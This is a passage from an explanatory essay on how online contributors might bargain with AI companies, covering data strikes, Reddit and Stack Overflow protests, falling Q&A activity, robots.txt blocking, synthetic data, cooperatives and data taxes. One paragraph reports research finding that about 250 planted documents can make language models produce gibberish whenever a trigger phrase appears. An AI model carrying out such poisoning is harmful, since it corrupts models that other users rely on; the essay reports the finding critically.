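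With everybody's ratings, the site found 77.4 per cent of these films. A boycott by 30 per cent of users reduced this to 53.9 per cent, while a strike by the same number reduced it only to 76.7 per cent. But the strike still destroyed half the benefit of personal recommendations, because showing everyone the same highly rated films would have found about 76 per cent.

Much of that damage fell on the strikers themselves. Users who had not joined the strike lost about 25 per cent of the benefit of personalisation in a set of a million ratings, but only 4 per cent in a set of 20 million, because the remaining ratings covered most of the same preferences. A strike is therefore weakest against a company with a lot of data, and works better when the strikers have something in common. When half the women in the simulation went on strike, recommendations for the other women worsened about four times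 as much as those for everyone else.

Large language models also lose little when a small part of their data disappears. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a model's error caused by limited training text falls in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power 0.28. If a tenth of the text went missing at random, that part of the error would grow by about 3 per cent:

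(1 ÷ 0.9)^0.28 = 1.03

Losing half would raise it by about 21 per cent. The formula does not cover a strike that removed everything on one subject, such as all discussion of an obscure gear hub. That could seriously harm a model's answers on the subject.

A further problem with deleting old posts is that it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, as *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete its facial recognition models as well as the customers' photographs it had trained them on, but few contributors can count on a regulator to do this.

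People can also give their data to a rival company. An extra thousand ratings make little difference to a company with millions, but they can greatly improve the product of one with hardly any. In simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), data from 20 per cent of users could in some cases bring a small rival 80 per cent of the way to the larger company's best performance. The rival would still need money and customers.

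Data poisoning, or deliberately supplying misleading data, needs fewer people. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make language models of various sizes produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. This damage is narrow, however. Poisoning also harms other users and may be illegal, so it would be a risky basis for negotiation.

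### Protests at Reddit and Stack Overflow

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge other companies for access to its API, which their software uses to read the site. It wanted AI developers to stop taking posts for free, but the charges made several popular apps for browsing Reddit too expensive to run. In June thousands of boards closed to the public in protest, and some users deleted years of comments. Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them if their boards stayed closed. Most boards reopened. The charges remained, though Reddit exempted some apps for disabled people. The following year, it began requiring moderators to ask permission before making a public board private.

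Stack Overflow's moderators had more success that summer. The company had told them to stop removing most answers they suspected were AI-generated, and many stopped moderating. After about two months, they reached an agreement that gave them clearer grounds for removing such answers and covered continued public access to the site's archive. The moderators wanted better rules and didn't ask to be paid, so the company could agree fairly cheaply.

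Individual users had less success when they protested against Stack Overflow's licensing deal with OpenAI, announced in May 2024. A few deleted their best answers or replaced them with protest messages. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Contributors could not withdraw the Creative Commons licence on what they had already published.

Professional unions have won more than platform users. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes American screenwriters' 2023 agreement with film and television studios. Studios can't force writers to use AI, or use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union secured rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. These unions went on strike when studios needed new scripts and performances. The writers had less power over the use of old scripts, and did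 not settle whether studios must pay them for training AI on those scripts.

By contrast, a data union has no workplace where it can recruit, and its members may never have met. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that several groups calling themselves data unions had formed to demand payment for users. None has yet gained anything like the screenwriters' power over a large platform.

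### Falling contributions

Contributions can also fall without a protest. Stack Overflow's users published about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and about 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the weekly number had dropped to about 40,000.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had difficulty accessing ChatGPT. The others were about advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. After six months, Stack Overflow's activity was about 25 per cent lower than the comparison suggested it would have been without ChatGPT. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A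 Platforms?* gives a similar estimate of 28 per cent for questions by May 2023. Both estimates cover only the first few months. Monthly questions have since fallen by nearly 76 per cent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*, though some of that would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

People have mainly stopped asking easy questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7 per cent three years later. This is compatible with Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding that posts by beginners and experts fell by similar amounts, because experts can ask basic questions too, for instance when they learn a new programming language.

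AI does not explain all of the decline in questions. On a similar site for Ethereum, a system for running programs on a blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the site's experts had started leaving earlier. Its most established users wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9 per cent in 2022. Reddit may have lost hardly any questions, perhaps because people go there for opinions and company as well as facts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out an initial drop of more than 3.4 per cent in requests for information.

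The decline in posting on Stack Overflow has mostly hurt the forum. It has given contributors no leverage over AI companies, because nobody is offering to return in exchange for better terms. Many people now put their programming questions to a chatbot instead, so the company behind it can learn from conversations that rival developers and the public never see. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could help the leading companies stay ahead.

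Websites have also become harder to copy. Many use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text used to train AI models. They found that by 2024, websites had put about 5 per cent of its text off limits to AI crawlers, and over 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Most of the change came in a single year. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some sites add technical barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way for sites to charge crawlers for access.

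These restrictions can raise the price of fresh text, but the site's owner decides whether to use them and collects any payment. They can also keep out researchers and libraries that archive the web.

### Do developers still need contributors?

Contributors are in a weaker position if developers can replace them with synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, or with problems whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had learned to reason by attempting mathematics and programming problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. During this training it had no human-written solutions to imitate, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

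In 2024 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expected the decline of programming sites like Stack Overflow to limit the training of future models, since text from other models would probably be a poor replacement. By late 2026 people were asking far fewer questions there, but AI had become much better at programming, so the shortage of new public answers evidently did not hold it back. This is partly because a computer can test a program by running it. AI developers may also have learned from programmers' conversations with chatbots, in which case they still relied on unpaid contributions, though these were no longer public.

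Automatic checks help much less where nobody can write a reliable test. A computer can't tell whether a bicycle saddle will be comfortable after six hours or which repair shop in Leeds is honest. Developers often hire people to make difficult judgements. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, was paying these workers more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025. Bargaining power has shifted from people who wrote ordinary text years ago to specialists who can supply something new.

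DeepSeek built its reasoning model from DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from a vast amount of text. Synthetic data likewise comes from models that first learned from people. The people who wrote that text may still have a moral claim to some of the proceeds, but they can no longer threaten to withhold their writing.

### Cooperatives, commons and dividends

A small payment to each contributor makes sense mainly if the problem is an unpaid wage. Critics who think the problem is rent, or the enclosure of shared knowledge, tend to favour other remedies:

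| Proposal | What it treats as the problem | Who receives the money? | What would the mechanic get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data union | An unpaid wage | Individual contributors | Probably a very small payment |
| Platform cooperative | Rent that a platform's owners collect | The members, or projects they choose | A vote, and perhaps a share of any surplus |
| Commons licence and public funding | Private control of shared knowledge | Organisations that maintain it | Free access to what others write |
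| Tax and public dividend | Rent from knowledge that society produced | Everybody | The same as someone who has never posted |

In a platform cooperative, the people who use or supply a site also own it. Stocksy, a Canadian stock photography site, belongs to its photographers and pays them at least half of what each licence brings in. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members choose which medical researchers may use their health records, but doesn't pay them for giving access.

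Large platforms are harder to convert. In 2017 some Twitter users asked the company to study selling itself to its users, but shareholders rejected the idea with about 95 per cent of the vote. A new cooperative would have to persuade people to leave a site where their friends are. If the mechanic's forum were a cooperative, its members could decide whether to license their posts and how to spend the income, but they still could not stop an AI company from using copies it already had.

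A commons licence governs permission to use a work rather than ownership of it. The licences used by Wikipedia and Stack Overflow require anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms. If a language model counted as an adapted version, its developer might have to release it under the same licence, but it is far from clear that a model does count.

The licence also brings in no money, and AI companies impose costs on Wikipedia. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Later that year, it reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8 per cent, which it attributed partly to search engines and chatbots answering questions themselves. Fewer visitors could mean fewer editors and donors. The foundation sells companies a faster and more convenient connection to its articles, and Google has been a customer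 since 2022. The money helps maintain the encyclopaedia, so it addresses the damage to the commons without anyone calculating each editor's share.

Public funding could do the same on a larger scale. There is good evidence that companies benefit from Wikipedia. Vincent, Hecht and Sen cite an experiment in which Google's search results became much less useful after researchers hid the links to Wikipedia.

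A tax would not require companies to agree. Its supporters often point to Alaska, which invests part of its oil income and pays every resident a yearly dividend. If AI companies profit from knowledge that everyone helped to create, dividing the money equally is easier to justify than guessing what each person contributed. In theory, a tax on rent does little harm to production, because a landowner can't respond by making less land. But an AI company's revenue also pays for chips and engineers, so taxing all of it could discourage useful investment. Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that governments could impose such taxes on powerful companies or co-ordinate them across borders.

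A 10 per cent tax on what the leading chatbot companies earned from consumers in 2025 would have raised:

$14.2 billion × 10% = $1.42 billion

That would be about 17 cents for each person in the world. It would also cover the Wikimedia Foundation's expenses, roughly $200 million a year, for seven years.
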